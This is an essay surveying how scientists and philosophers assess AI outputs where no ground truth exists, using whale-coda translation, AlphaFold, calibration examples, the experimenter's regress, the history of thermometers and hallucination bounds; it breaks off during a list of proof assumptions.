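# AI outputs in new scientific and social domains where no ground truth exists to check them

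## Opacity, ground truth and what counts as a check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce theories, molecular structures, translations and predictions about people in areas where nobody knows the right answer. An output can read well, follow the formal rules of its field and still be false, and its users may have no way to find out. Philosophers, computer scientists and laboratory researchers have worked on this problem and disagree about how serious it is.

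Whale translation is a simple case. Sperm whales exchange codas, short patterned sequences of clicks, and *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) still lists working out what codas encode as a goal for the field. Biologists have catalogued about twenty-two types of coda without learning what any of them means, according to Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*. Suppose a program translated one recording as "Have you seen any orcas today?" The question is grammatical, and a whale might plausibly ask it, but no person understands codas well enough to check the translation. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, asked how anyone could tell whether such a translator works, given that false translations may be fluent and plausible. The translator might be excellent, but a worthless one could produce equally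 good English.

### Why ground truth goes missing

Ground truth is an answer that somebody has established independently of the system under test, and against which they can score its output. For a French translator, a bilingual person can provide it. For whales, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, had to imagine a provider: a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. They defined a translator's error as the probability that it disagrees with the mermaid on a randomly drawn whale utterance x:

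error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ]

Here f is the translator and g is the mermaid. The definition is exact, but nobody can compute the number because nobody has g. Even the mermaid would struggle to translate some things. Sperm whales navigate by sonar, and English has few words for that, so the best she could offer might be "(something about echolocation)".

Ground truth can be missing because the predicted outcome hasn't happened yet. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf 2025) takes as a case study the weather model GenCast, whose forecasts anyone can check once the day arrives. Climate projections can take much longer to check. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the example of a projected sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. If such a projection runs to the end of the century, many of the people who act on it will never see it checked.

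Sometimes a test exists but is impractical to run on every output. Laboratories can measure the shape of a protein with X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy, so a biologist could check any single predicted structure. But no one could check them all, because a protein of only 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, according to a figure Rathkopf cites.

Other tests are impossible. A language model can predict how farmers in 1850 would have answered a modern opinion survey, but nobody can survey those farmers to check the predictions.

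Lastly, experts may disagree about what would count as a correct answer, and then more data may not help. Researchers at Project CETI, a nonprofit that studies sperm whale communication, reported vowel-like patterns in the whales' clicks. Marine biologists objected that the patterns were more likely recording artifacts or by-products of alertness (Science News, *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*). Whale researcher Luke Rendell has suggested that codas may work more like music than like language (Sierra Club, *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?*). If he is right, the mermaid would have little to translate, and the question about orcas would be a mistake however good the software.

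Researchers can sometimes recover part of a missing answer. Biologists play recorded calls back to animals and watch what they do. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, describes how Laela Sayigh's team identified 20 whistle types that several bottlenose dolphins share, then broadcast recordings underwater while drones watched from above. Playback yields real ground truth for a narrower question, namely how an animal behaves when it hears the call. Pilcher reports the same gap in research on dogs that press buttons to play recorded words. Many dogs respond appropriately to the words, and critics reply that this leaves open what the words mean to the dog. Playback also has a price for the animals: whales have fallen silent, swum away and even charged research boats, according to Fishman, in *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*

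### Following an output and telling whether it is true

People often attribute the difficulty to AI being a black box. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave that complaint its standard form when writing about computer simulations. In a passage from a 2004 book that Beisbart quotes, he called many of them epistemically opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of their steps.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) makes the definition of opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. A student who has not yet read a proof faces the weaker kind of opacity and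 can remove it by reading. The stronger kind is the one that matters for AI, because a person cannot learn all the relevant steps, even with effort.

Beisbart objects that the definition leaves "relevant elements" vague. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the state of the ocean in each year, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He credits Juan Durán and Nico Formanek with a revised definition, under which a process is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. He finds this too narrow, since a person may also fail to understand *why* a result came out as it did. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from the limits of the person.

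Language models are opaque on any of these readings. Schliesser (2026) points out in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output as it appears, and it is far from clear that they could always do so afterwards.

Whether people can follow how an output came about is a separate question from whether they can tell that it is true, and an example from mathematics shows the difference. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It is a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the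 Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians could not follow the proof and that Alpöge had published no paper explaining it in ordinary language.

The proof is nonetheless correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several checking programs in different programming languages had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that Lean's core checker rejected none of them.

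Readable arguments often fail. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Outside mathematics, the failure can be easier to see. For example, anyone can understand the argument that codas are words because people exchange words when they socialise and whales exchange codas when they socialise, but the premises don't support the conclusion.

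Even when a checker has certified that code proves a formal statement, a person still has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It can be much harder, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found with a result in physics in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The check works by reducing what people have to read from millions of lines to one statement. No such statement exists for a whale translator, because nobody can write down in advance what would make its English correct.

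In science about the physical world, checking every step of a computation is not enough. It can show that an ocean simulation solves its equations correctly, but Beisbart distinguishes this from whether the equations describe the real ocean. To find that out, somebody has to observe the ocean, or at least look at how well similar simulations have done before.

### Hallucination, calibration and distribution shift

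A hallucination is a plausible but false output that originates in the model rather than in faulty data. A model that repeats an error from a medical textbook is not hallucinating. In Rathkopf's examples of hallucination, image-generating systems have added a fracture-like line to a scan of an unbroken bone, and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting molecular structure, has generated detailed structure where none exists.

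Identifying a hallucination with confidence requires ground truth. In machine translation, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes a collection of "detached" hallucinations, translations with large segments unrelated to the source text. Human annotators compared source with translation and found 111 in one language pair and 189 in another. Nobody could make this comparison for a translation of whale communication. Because these errors were rare, the researchers searched text from outside their models' usual subject matter to gather enough of them. That choice of text doesn't show how much more often the models failed there, but it is consistent with a general worry about unfamiliar material.

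That worry is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a model and the cases on which people now use it. The shift would matter less if a model's stated confidence fell whenever its accuracy did. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Developers can measure calibration only where they have the correct answers.

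Suppose a model predicts whether chemical compounds dissolve in water. Its developers test it on 200 familiar compounds, and a chemist then uses it on 200 compounds from a new chemical family.

| Stated confidence | Predictions in each set | Right, familiar compounds | Right, new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 62 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| 75% on average | 200 | 150 | 110 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on familiar compounds. On the new family, its average confidence is still 75%, but only 55% of its predictions are right. The chemist has no measurements yet and sees only the first two columns, which don't show this drop in accuracy. Even perfect calibration can be of little use. If a model gave every familiar compound 75% confidence and got 150 of 200 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the 50 mistakes.

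AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each small part of a predicted protein. Its developers trained the component that produces the score on experimentally validated structures. When a biologist runs the system on a new protein, the score comes from the network's internal state alone and, in Rathkopf's words, "no comparison to ground truth is made". Rathkopf still defends the score because high-scoring predictions have very consistently matched later experiments. This record is strong evidence for proteins similar to those that laboratories later measured, but it gets weaker as proteins become less similar to them. Rathkopf also warns that past success is no guarantee in novel settings.

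### How a model produces an output

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text in its training data more probable. Facts enter the model through what people have written. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

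They also tried imaginary whale talk. One text opened with the question about orcas and a remark about coming back from the reef, then mentioned sea turtles at the reef. A second text had the same ending but opened with the speaker's mother and the ocean basin. The two openings were about equally probable, at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ each, but the complete texts had probabilities of about 10⁻²² and 10⁻²⁶ respectively. This 10,000-fold difference reflects how well the parts of each text fit together. A string of gibberish scored 10⁻⁷². A calculation like this is good at weeding out nonsense, and it uses no whale recordings.

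Diffusion models generate images, molecules and weather maps by removing noise. Developers add random noise to real examples in many small steps until almost nothing else remains. The model learns to reverse these steps by estimating, at each one, how to change the noisy data to make it more probable under the distribution of the training examples. This estimate approximates the gradient of log q(x), where q(x) is the probability density of that data at x. To make something new, the software starts from pure noise and applies the learned corrections one after another.

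Neural networks tend to learn a smoothed version of this gradient, and the smoothing fills gaps in the data. Rathkopf describes an experiment by Aithal and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on points drawn from eight well-separated clusters. Because they had built the clusters, they knew that a point generated between two of them was false. A chemist whose data show a similar gap cannot be so sure, because the missing molecules may be impossible or may not have been made yet.

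Neither procedure includes a step that compares the output with the world. The world does influence the output during training, through the data and, for systems like AlphaFold, through scoring against measured structures. A language model can also call on a search engine or a laboratory instrument, but the tool then makes the contact with the world and the model receives the result as further input. On its own, the procedure favours outputs that resemble the training data. Rathkopf observes that generative models capture nearby patterns better than distant ones, so a protein may consist of chemically sound fragments and still fold into an unstable shape. Inspecting each fragment separately would not reveal this error.

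The model WhAM generates sperm whale codas that resemble real ones but carry no meaning. Its developers trained it to fill in missing stretches of recorded codas, and it can turn the sound of a finger snap into convincing whale clicks. Fishman reports that the developers asked marine biologists and acousticians to tell its codas from real ones, and that the experts pointed to odd volumes and to rhythms closer to echolocation. The experts could judge only the sound, because there was no meaning to check.

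### Where the truth to score against comes from

The procedure that generates the outputs supplies no ground truth, so researchers have to get it elsewhere or work without it. Philosophers mostly ask what would justify a person in believing an output that can't be scored. One answer, reliabilism, is that the belief is justified if the output comes from a process that usually yields truth, even if nobody can follow that process. Mathematicians stipulate the truth, as Goldwasser and colleagues did in their mermaid example, and prove how often a system must get it wrong under stated assumptions.

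Experimenters test models on questions whose answers they already know. When they test people instead, only the experimenters know which outputs are wrong. Both designs give clean scores, but they rely on questions that somebody has already settled. Applying the results to unsettled questions is a distribution shift.

In laboratory and field research, scientists usually have to wait to check an AI prediction until someone makes the compound or the storm comes. Theoretical physicists often have no measurement to wait for, so they rely on specialists who rework the calculation, or on a formal proof. Researchers who use AI to simulate survey respondents can ask real people the same questions, if those people are alive and willing to answer.

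Researchers can also check an output for a property that any true answer should have. Paradise and colleagues propose checking whether a translated conversation makes more sense in its original order than shuffled. To see whether the test worked, they ran it on human languages, for which they had reference translations.

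## Philosophical arguments about trusting outputs that cannot be checked

### The experimenter's regress

Long before AI, scientists struggled to check results when they did not know the right answer. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which general relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar that a passing wave would set vibrating, and he reported about seven signals a day. Other physicists doubted him, partly because so much radiation implied that the universe would soon burn itself up. Six more experiments detected no waves. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of a chapter by the sociologist Harry Collins, reports that Weber criticised all six and that some of his own critics found fault with five of them.

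Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and identified in it a problem he called the experimenter's regress. To learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. A failed replication therefore could not settle the dispute by itself. Weber could say that the other detectors were bad, and his critics could say the same of his.

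By about 1975, Collins (2011) recalls, nobody except Weber believed in the signals. Collins's interviews showed that physicists judged the experiments partly by things like the experimenter's reputation, nationality and university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have decided the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, because physicists might gossip about reputations even when good scientific criteria exist.

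Physicists usually address this problem by testing a detector with a signal of known size, which they call calibration. This is unrelated to the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, Franklin (1999) disputed Collins's scepticism about experimental evidence. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin holds that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it.

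Collins answers that the pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. It pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it, and Weber could have resisted his critics longer by rejecting the comparison. Collins denies ever calling those critics irrational or replication impossible. He claims that a test with a substitute signal persuades only people who already agree that the substitute resembles the real thing. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far larger instruments.

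Developers who test a whale translator on human languages are also using a substitute signal. A good score is evidence that the translator works on whales only if whale communication resembles human language in the ways the software relies on, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Thermometers before temperature

In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang studied a case that went better, asking how anyone could have validated the first thermometers without a temperature scale to compare them with. A maker could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on any thermometer and divide the space between into a hundred degrees, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between those points. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26, according to NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

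Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists want to know a quantity X, here temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, the height of the liquid. They need a law X = f(Y) to infer X from Y. To test the law, they would have to know X already, but they can learn X only through the law.

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to get around this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the expected temperature. When the calculation gave 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol thermometer 33.7, so he judged mercury more accurate. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

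In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354°C and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault needed almost no theory of heat for this test, only the principle that an object has one temperature at a time.

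Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but this did not prove it was right. Thermometers that had all jammed at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. The test also could not have decided between two types that were each consistent but disagreed with each other. The physicist Ernst Mach doubted that there was a correct answer to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid.

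Chang's answer is that scientists make progress by what he calls epistemic iteration. They start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build better instruments, and then use those to correct the standard. Claude Pouillet, for example, measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers. None had a secure foundation, but their readings converged on about −40°C. The evidence was thinner still for furnace temperatures. Chang, as quoted in the NYU notes, judged that the standards favoured by critics of the potter Josiah Wedgwood were as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

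The value of such agreement depends on why the instruments agree. Pouillet's instruments relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to share an error. But language models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. If three of them translate a whale's coda the same way, they may all have picked up the same human assumption about what a whale would say.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

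Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a way to justify belief in the results of opaque simulations. They called it computational reliabilism, and Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out its parts. The argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a process that usually yields truth produced it.
2. People can have evidence that a computation is such a process without knowing all its steps.
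3. They can therefore be justified in believing the result of an opaque computation.

The second premise needs the most support, and Durán and Formanek list several kinds of evidence for it. Programmers can verify that the software solves its equations correctly. Scientists can validate its results against measurements and check whether they hold when the assumptions change slightly. Experts can judge whether it all makes sense.

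Zakharova thinks that this works for traditional simulations but not for AlphaFold's predictions about new proteins. Those predictions can't be compared with a general theory of protein folding, because none exists, or with measurements of the new structures, which haven't been made. Experts also can't vouch for an output that goes beyond what they know. She accepts that AlphaFold is reliable enough to use, but argues that the standard procedures can't establish this for new proteins, which are the cases the system is needed for.

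Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, the generality problem. Suppose laboratories have checked 1,000 of a model's predictions and 950 were right. Of the 900 about familiar molecules, 891 were right, and of the 100 about unfamiliar ones, 59 were. If the next prediction concerns an unfamiliar molecule, we can describe the process that produced it as right 95% of the time or as right 59% of the time, and both descriptions are true of the same software. The narrower figure is clearly more relevant here, but if the molecule belongs to a class that nobody has measured, there is no narrower figure.

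The philosopher Eamon Duede coined the term "brute inductivism" for trusting a model purely because it has been right before. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) explains the objection that this turns the justification of scientific belief into bookkeeping, since a track record gives no reason why the successes should continue. An astronomer who predicts eclipses has a track record too, but she also has a theory of how the Moon moves, which she can use to judge which future cases resemble the past ones.

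Zakharova imagines a "science guru" who has often correctly predicted discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Nobody would treat the guru's next prediction as something science already knows. She compares the case to a lottery in which only one ticket in a million wins, where a ticket holder can be almost certain of losing and still not know it.

This leads her to three claims that cannot all be true:

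- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, that is, beyond the reach of every human being.

Zakharova gives up the third. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as an institution can know things that no individual scientist has in mind. On her view, AlphaFold may have learned a principle of protein folding that nobody can decode, and that principle may be part of scientific knowledge.

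An AI system that has worked so far may have learned a general principle or just a patchwork of correlations. Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that a version of this holds for AI systems such as AlphaFold 2, whose success would be best explained by their accurately representing important aspects of their targets. If so, a track record is evidence that a system has learned something deeper than correlations, which could carry over to new cases. But the argument only applies to systems with a record of success. A whale translator has no such record yet, so the argument gives no reason to trust it.

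### Using a model to find ideas

Duede's own solution is to use opaque models only to decide what to test, where he argues that their opacity does no harm. The distinction, which Karl Popper made famous, is between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, a colleague or a neural network, but the evidence for it comes from the experiment she does afterwards.

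Rathkopf replies that people also rely on AI predictions before anyone has tested them. Scientists take AlphaFold's structures as approximately true and build further research on them, and backcountry skiers rely on AI weather forecasts before the weather arrives. Zakharova describes the same practice in drug discovery, where researchers design molecules around a predicted protein structure and later test the molecules but not the structure. Rathkopf concludes that a good model's output is partly justified before anyone tests it.

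Scientists' reliance on untested outputs doesn't show that they are entitled to rely on them, and Duede could simply say that they should stop. But his position protects science only where outputs are eventually tested. A chemist who treats a predicted compound as a mere idea will find out in the laboratory whether it was any good. If a biologist treats "Have you seen any orcas today?" as a mere idea about how to translate what a whale said, she has no experiment to run next. She can keep it as a hypothesis indefinitely, but she can't use it without treating it as at least partly justified.

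### The evidence connecting a model to its target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, limits what scientists can understand from a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. Scientists learn from models whose inner workings they ignore. For example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how mild preferences about neighbours can divide a city, and a sociologist can learn this without knowing how a programmer wrote the code.

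She compares two image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. It is opaque, but dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the classifier can help them understand the disease. The other was meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its accuracy alone could not show that facial structure is related to orientation, since it might have relied on grooming or pose. The two classifiers are about equally opaque, so the difference in how much they can help scientists understand comes from what scientists knew beforehand.

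If Sullivan is right, making models easier to inspect will often not help. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reach a similar conclusion about the common method of building a second, simpler model to explain the first one's outputs. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, there would have been no black box to explain. If it doesn't match, users cannot be sure that the explanation describes what the original did. They recommend that experts verify a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but when nobody knows the answer, experts have neither to check against.

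Opacity and link uncertainty are partly connected, however. Suppose engineers looked inside a whale translator and found that its output depended on the hum of the research boat's engine. They would have strong evidence that the translations had nothing to do with what the whales meant. Inspection can therefore undermine a supposed link, but it is much less able to establish one, because a model that responds only to the clicks may still translate them wrongly.

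### Why hallucination may be inevitable

Rathkopf gives the most detailed argument that scientists can rely on generative models. He begins by granting that such models will always hallucinate. Mathematicians had already proved a lower bound on hallucination for certain language models, but he wanted arguments that also cover systems that generate a whole molecule or weather map at once.

His first argument is that the outputs of these models are so complex, and the number of possible ones so astronomical, that no realistic set of training data contains enough information to determine which correspond to something real. The Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures in 2020, a tiny number compared with the possible sequences for even a short protein. A model meant to go beyond its examples must therefore produce outputs that the data hardly constrain, and some of these will be wrong.

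The last step is a reasonable expectation but doesn't strictly follow. A child who learns the rule for multiplication from a few hundred examples can get every further product right, although those examples are a tiny fraction of all products. The argument works only if the target has no simple rule or the model has not found it. That is plausible for proteins and weather, but in a new domain nobody can say whether it holds.

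The second argument is geometric. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, and the ones that look like a human hand form thin surfaces in the space of all arrangements. When training data lie on several separate surfaces, the network smooths across the gaps between them, and an output from one of these gaps may be a hand with six fingers. Rathkopf thinks even a massive increase in training data will not remove such errors.

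Neither argument shows how often hallucinations occur, and errors that are inevitable in this sense can still be rare or easy to catch. In the experiment with artificial clusters of points, Aithal and colleagues noticed that hallucinated points tended to be unstable while the model was removing noise. By discarding the unstable points, they eliminated 95% of hallucinations and kept the vast majority of good outputs.

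### Error or discovery

Aithal and colleagues could do this because they had defined hallucination in terms of the data. For them, an output x is a hallucination if

q(x) ≤ ε

where ε is a small threshold. In other words, an output is a hallucination if it lies where the density of real data, q(x), is close to zero.

Rathkopf objects that this would throw out discoveries. Science looks for things that aren't in the existing data, so an output that falls between known cases may be a mistake or an important discovery. A new kind of molecule would count as a hallucination by definition. He argues that outputs must be judged against the phenomenon itself, because the data are only a means of learning about it and are shaped by how people collected them.

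What counts as an error depends partly on how people interpret the output. Rathkopf gives the example of a website that generates realistic pictures of cats. The cats don't exist, so anyone who takes the pictures as photographs of particular cats is mistaken, but someone who takes them as examples of what cats look like can learn something true.

His definition fits the aims of science better than the one based on data, but it is harder to apply. A researcher can estimate how far an output lies from the training data, but to find out whether the output misrepresents the phenomenon, she needs to know something about the phenomenon itself.

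### Corrosive hallucinations and how to filter them

In the 2025 version of his paper, Rathkopf set out to define the errors that threaten science, which he called corrosive hallucinations. These errors are epistemically disruptive, meaning they change what researchers conclude or do and are not deliberate simplifications like the physicist's frictionless plane. They also resist anticipation, meaning nobody has a method for telling when they are more likely.

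The second feature explains why generative models are harder to manage than classifiers. If software that labels X-rays does badly on underexposed images, a researcher can find this out by varying the exposure and counting the wrong labels. But a generated protein can be wrong in countless ways, and correcting one fault may introduce another.

Rathkopf answers the threat by arguing that scientists use a model within a workflow, a sequence of steps that uses prior knowledge to catch or flag errors, rather than relying on the model alone. During training, developers can penalise structures in which atoms sit impossibly close together. Afterwards, confidence scores or disagreement between repeated runs can show which parts of an output to ignore. The physical laws in such a workflow rest largely on measurements outside the training data, so applying them can catch errors that the data alone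 would let through. Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its many ties with other scientific products and with the scientific community.

For a reliabilist, removing errors amounts to having evidence that the remaining outputs are true, though one might object that the two are different. Suppose a model produces 100 structures, of which 70 are right. A filter discards 20 of the 30 wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 of the right ones. Of the 75 that remain, 65 are right, so the process's accuracy has risen from 70% to 87%. Each remaining structure is more likely to be right than before, even though nobody has examined it individually.

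The revised version of August 2026 drops the term "corrosive hallucination" and defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents its target under the standard interpretation of such outputs, does so non-strategically, and does so because of the model's generative activity, not its training data or the user's input. An error that scientists had learned to anticipate was no longer corrosive under the old definition, but it still counts as a hallucination under the new one. The workflow is meant to keep such errors from spreading into later conclusions.

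Rathkopf also replaced one of his two main examples, the weather model GenCast, with another called SEEDS, and he now argues that workflows should be evaluated separately from the models inside them. Most importantly, he now limits his conclusion, saying that scientists can build such workflows only where they already have sufficiently mature knowledge of the target.

### When there is little prior knowledge

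The whale translator shows how much this limit excludes. Its developers have no law of whale meaning that they could use to penalise bad translations during training. They could attach a confidence score to each sentence, but they couldn't test whether the scores were calibrated. They do know English and something about the sea, so they could reject a translation that mentions traffic lights.

Suppose that only one of 100 translations is correct and that 60 of the others are absurd. A filter that removes all the absurd ones leaves 40, which raises the share of correct translations from 1% to 2.5%. A reader would now see only sensible remarks about squid and calves, but 39 of the 40 would still be wrong. The filter works as intended, but it makes the output much more convincing and only slightly more reliable.

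Rathkopf objects that filters built on data can discard discoveries, but filters built on prior knowledge can too. If whales had some equivalent of traffic lights, such a filter would keep the developers from finding out. He has a good answer for proteins, because the rule that atoms can't overlap is far better supported than any single surprising structure. But when the prior knowledge is mostly guesswork, we don't have that reason to prefer it to the output.

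The history of the thermometer suggests that the limit need not be permanent. In 1776, when scientists had no mature theory of temperature, the Royal Society appointed a committee because good thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees. Some seventy years later, scientists had a reliable thermometer, though the theory that vindicated it was still to come. They managed this because they could start from their rough sense of hot and cold and correct it through repeated experiments, boiling more water whenever they liked.

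In whale research, playback experiments give biologists a rough first standard for checking AI outputs, and they might refine it. Someone using a language model to predict the opinions of farmers in 1850 can compare the predictions with letters and newspapers that the model hasn't seen, but can't ask those farmers anything new. In a domain like that, researchers may never know enough to build a reliable workflow, however good the models become.

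### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. This worry applies even when AI outputs are correct.

Messeri and Crockett start from the observation that people easily mistake access to knowledge for having it. People who work with an expert or a search engine tend to overestimate how much they could explain by themselves. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to have the same effect and describe three illusions that scientists may have. A scientist may believe she understands a phenomenon because she has a model that predicts it. She may believe she is exploring every testable hypothesis when she is exploring only those that AI tools can test. And she may believe the tools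 have no point of view, although they reflect their training data and the people who built them. If many scientists adopt the same tools, whole fields could converge on the same questions and methods, leaving fewer people who might notice what was missing.

One argument for trusting AI outputs that can't be checked is that scientists have always depended on work they can't follow. No single physicist understands every part of a large particle detector, and physics has not suffered for it. But a physicist can ask a colleague for reasons, and the colleague belongs to a profession that punishes carelessness. Zakharova reports that Duede draws this contrast between human experts and deep learning systems. A popular model's mistake could also mislead thousands of laboratories, rather than the one that a colleague's mistake would affect.

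Zakharova's own position suggests another answer: if scientific knowledge can include things that no scientist grasps, AI can add to it without improving anyone's understanding. This defends AI's contribution to knowledge but concedes much of what Messeri and Crockett feared. Sullivan's view is more hopeful, because it allows an opaque model to give people real understanding when good evidence links the model to what it represents. That evidence is missing for whale codas, so Sullivan's view can't justify the same hope there.

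Messeri and Crockett's argument is also a prediction about psychology, and it doesn't show how often scientists fall for these illusions. Much of their evidence comes from other settings. In some experiments, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to explain them step by step, and then lowered their ratings. Trying to explain a zip exposes gaps in their understanding because the explanation has to end with the zip closing. But a fluent explanation of what a whale meant could go on for pages without contradicting any known fact.

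## Mathematical results linking discovery to error

Rathkopf argues that generative models will always hallucinate, but his arguments don't give a rate. Mathematicians have derived a rate for certain language models, though Rathkopf doubts that it applies to scientific models. They started from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a biologist catches 200 moths, and 30 of them belong to species she has caught exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next moth belongs to a new species is 30/200, or 15%. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

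The estimate works because the next moth she catches is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 200 and set aside. The species of the moth set aside is absent from the other 199 only if that moth is one of the 30 singletons, which has a 15% chance. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything absent from a sample. She can calculate the estimate without knowing anything about the species she has missed, and its typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of size n.

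The same count works for text. A monofact is a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. If the rate is 30%, about 30% of new documents from the same source will contain a statement that is not in the training data.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to language models. Its typical fact is that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. No rule would let a reader infer this from other facts. If half of all such facts in the training data are monofacts, about half of those in future text will be new. A model that imitates the text well must therefore describe lunches absent from its training data about half the time. The model has no information about which of these lunches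 happened, and possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so nearly all of these descriptions will be false.

Calibration here concerns the probability with which a model generates a statement, because the model doesn't attach a confidence to its statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with about the same probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why the first stage of training pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it is likely to generate, scaling all those probabilities down would improve its training score, so a well-trained model should have little of this excess left.

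The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here M is the monofact rate, C is the calibration error, n is the number of training documents, and there are at least eˢ false statements for every true one. Suppose M is 30% and C is 5%. With a million documents, a million false statements per true one and δ = 1%, the last two terms are only 0.03 and 0.6 percentage points, so at least 24% of the model's outputs must be false.

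The proof needs these assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source of text that doesn't change, and the model generates text without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind.
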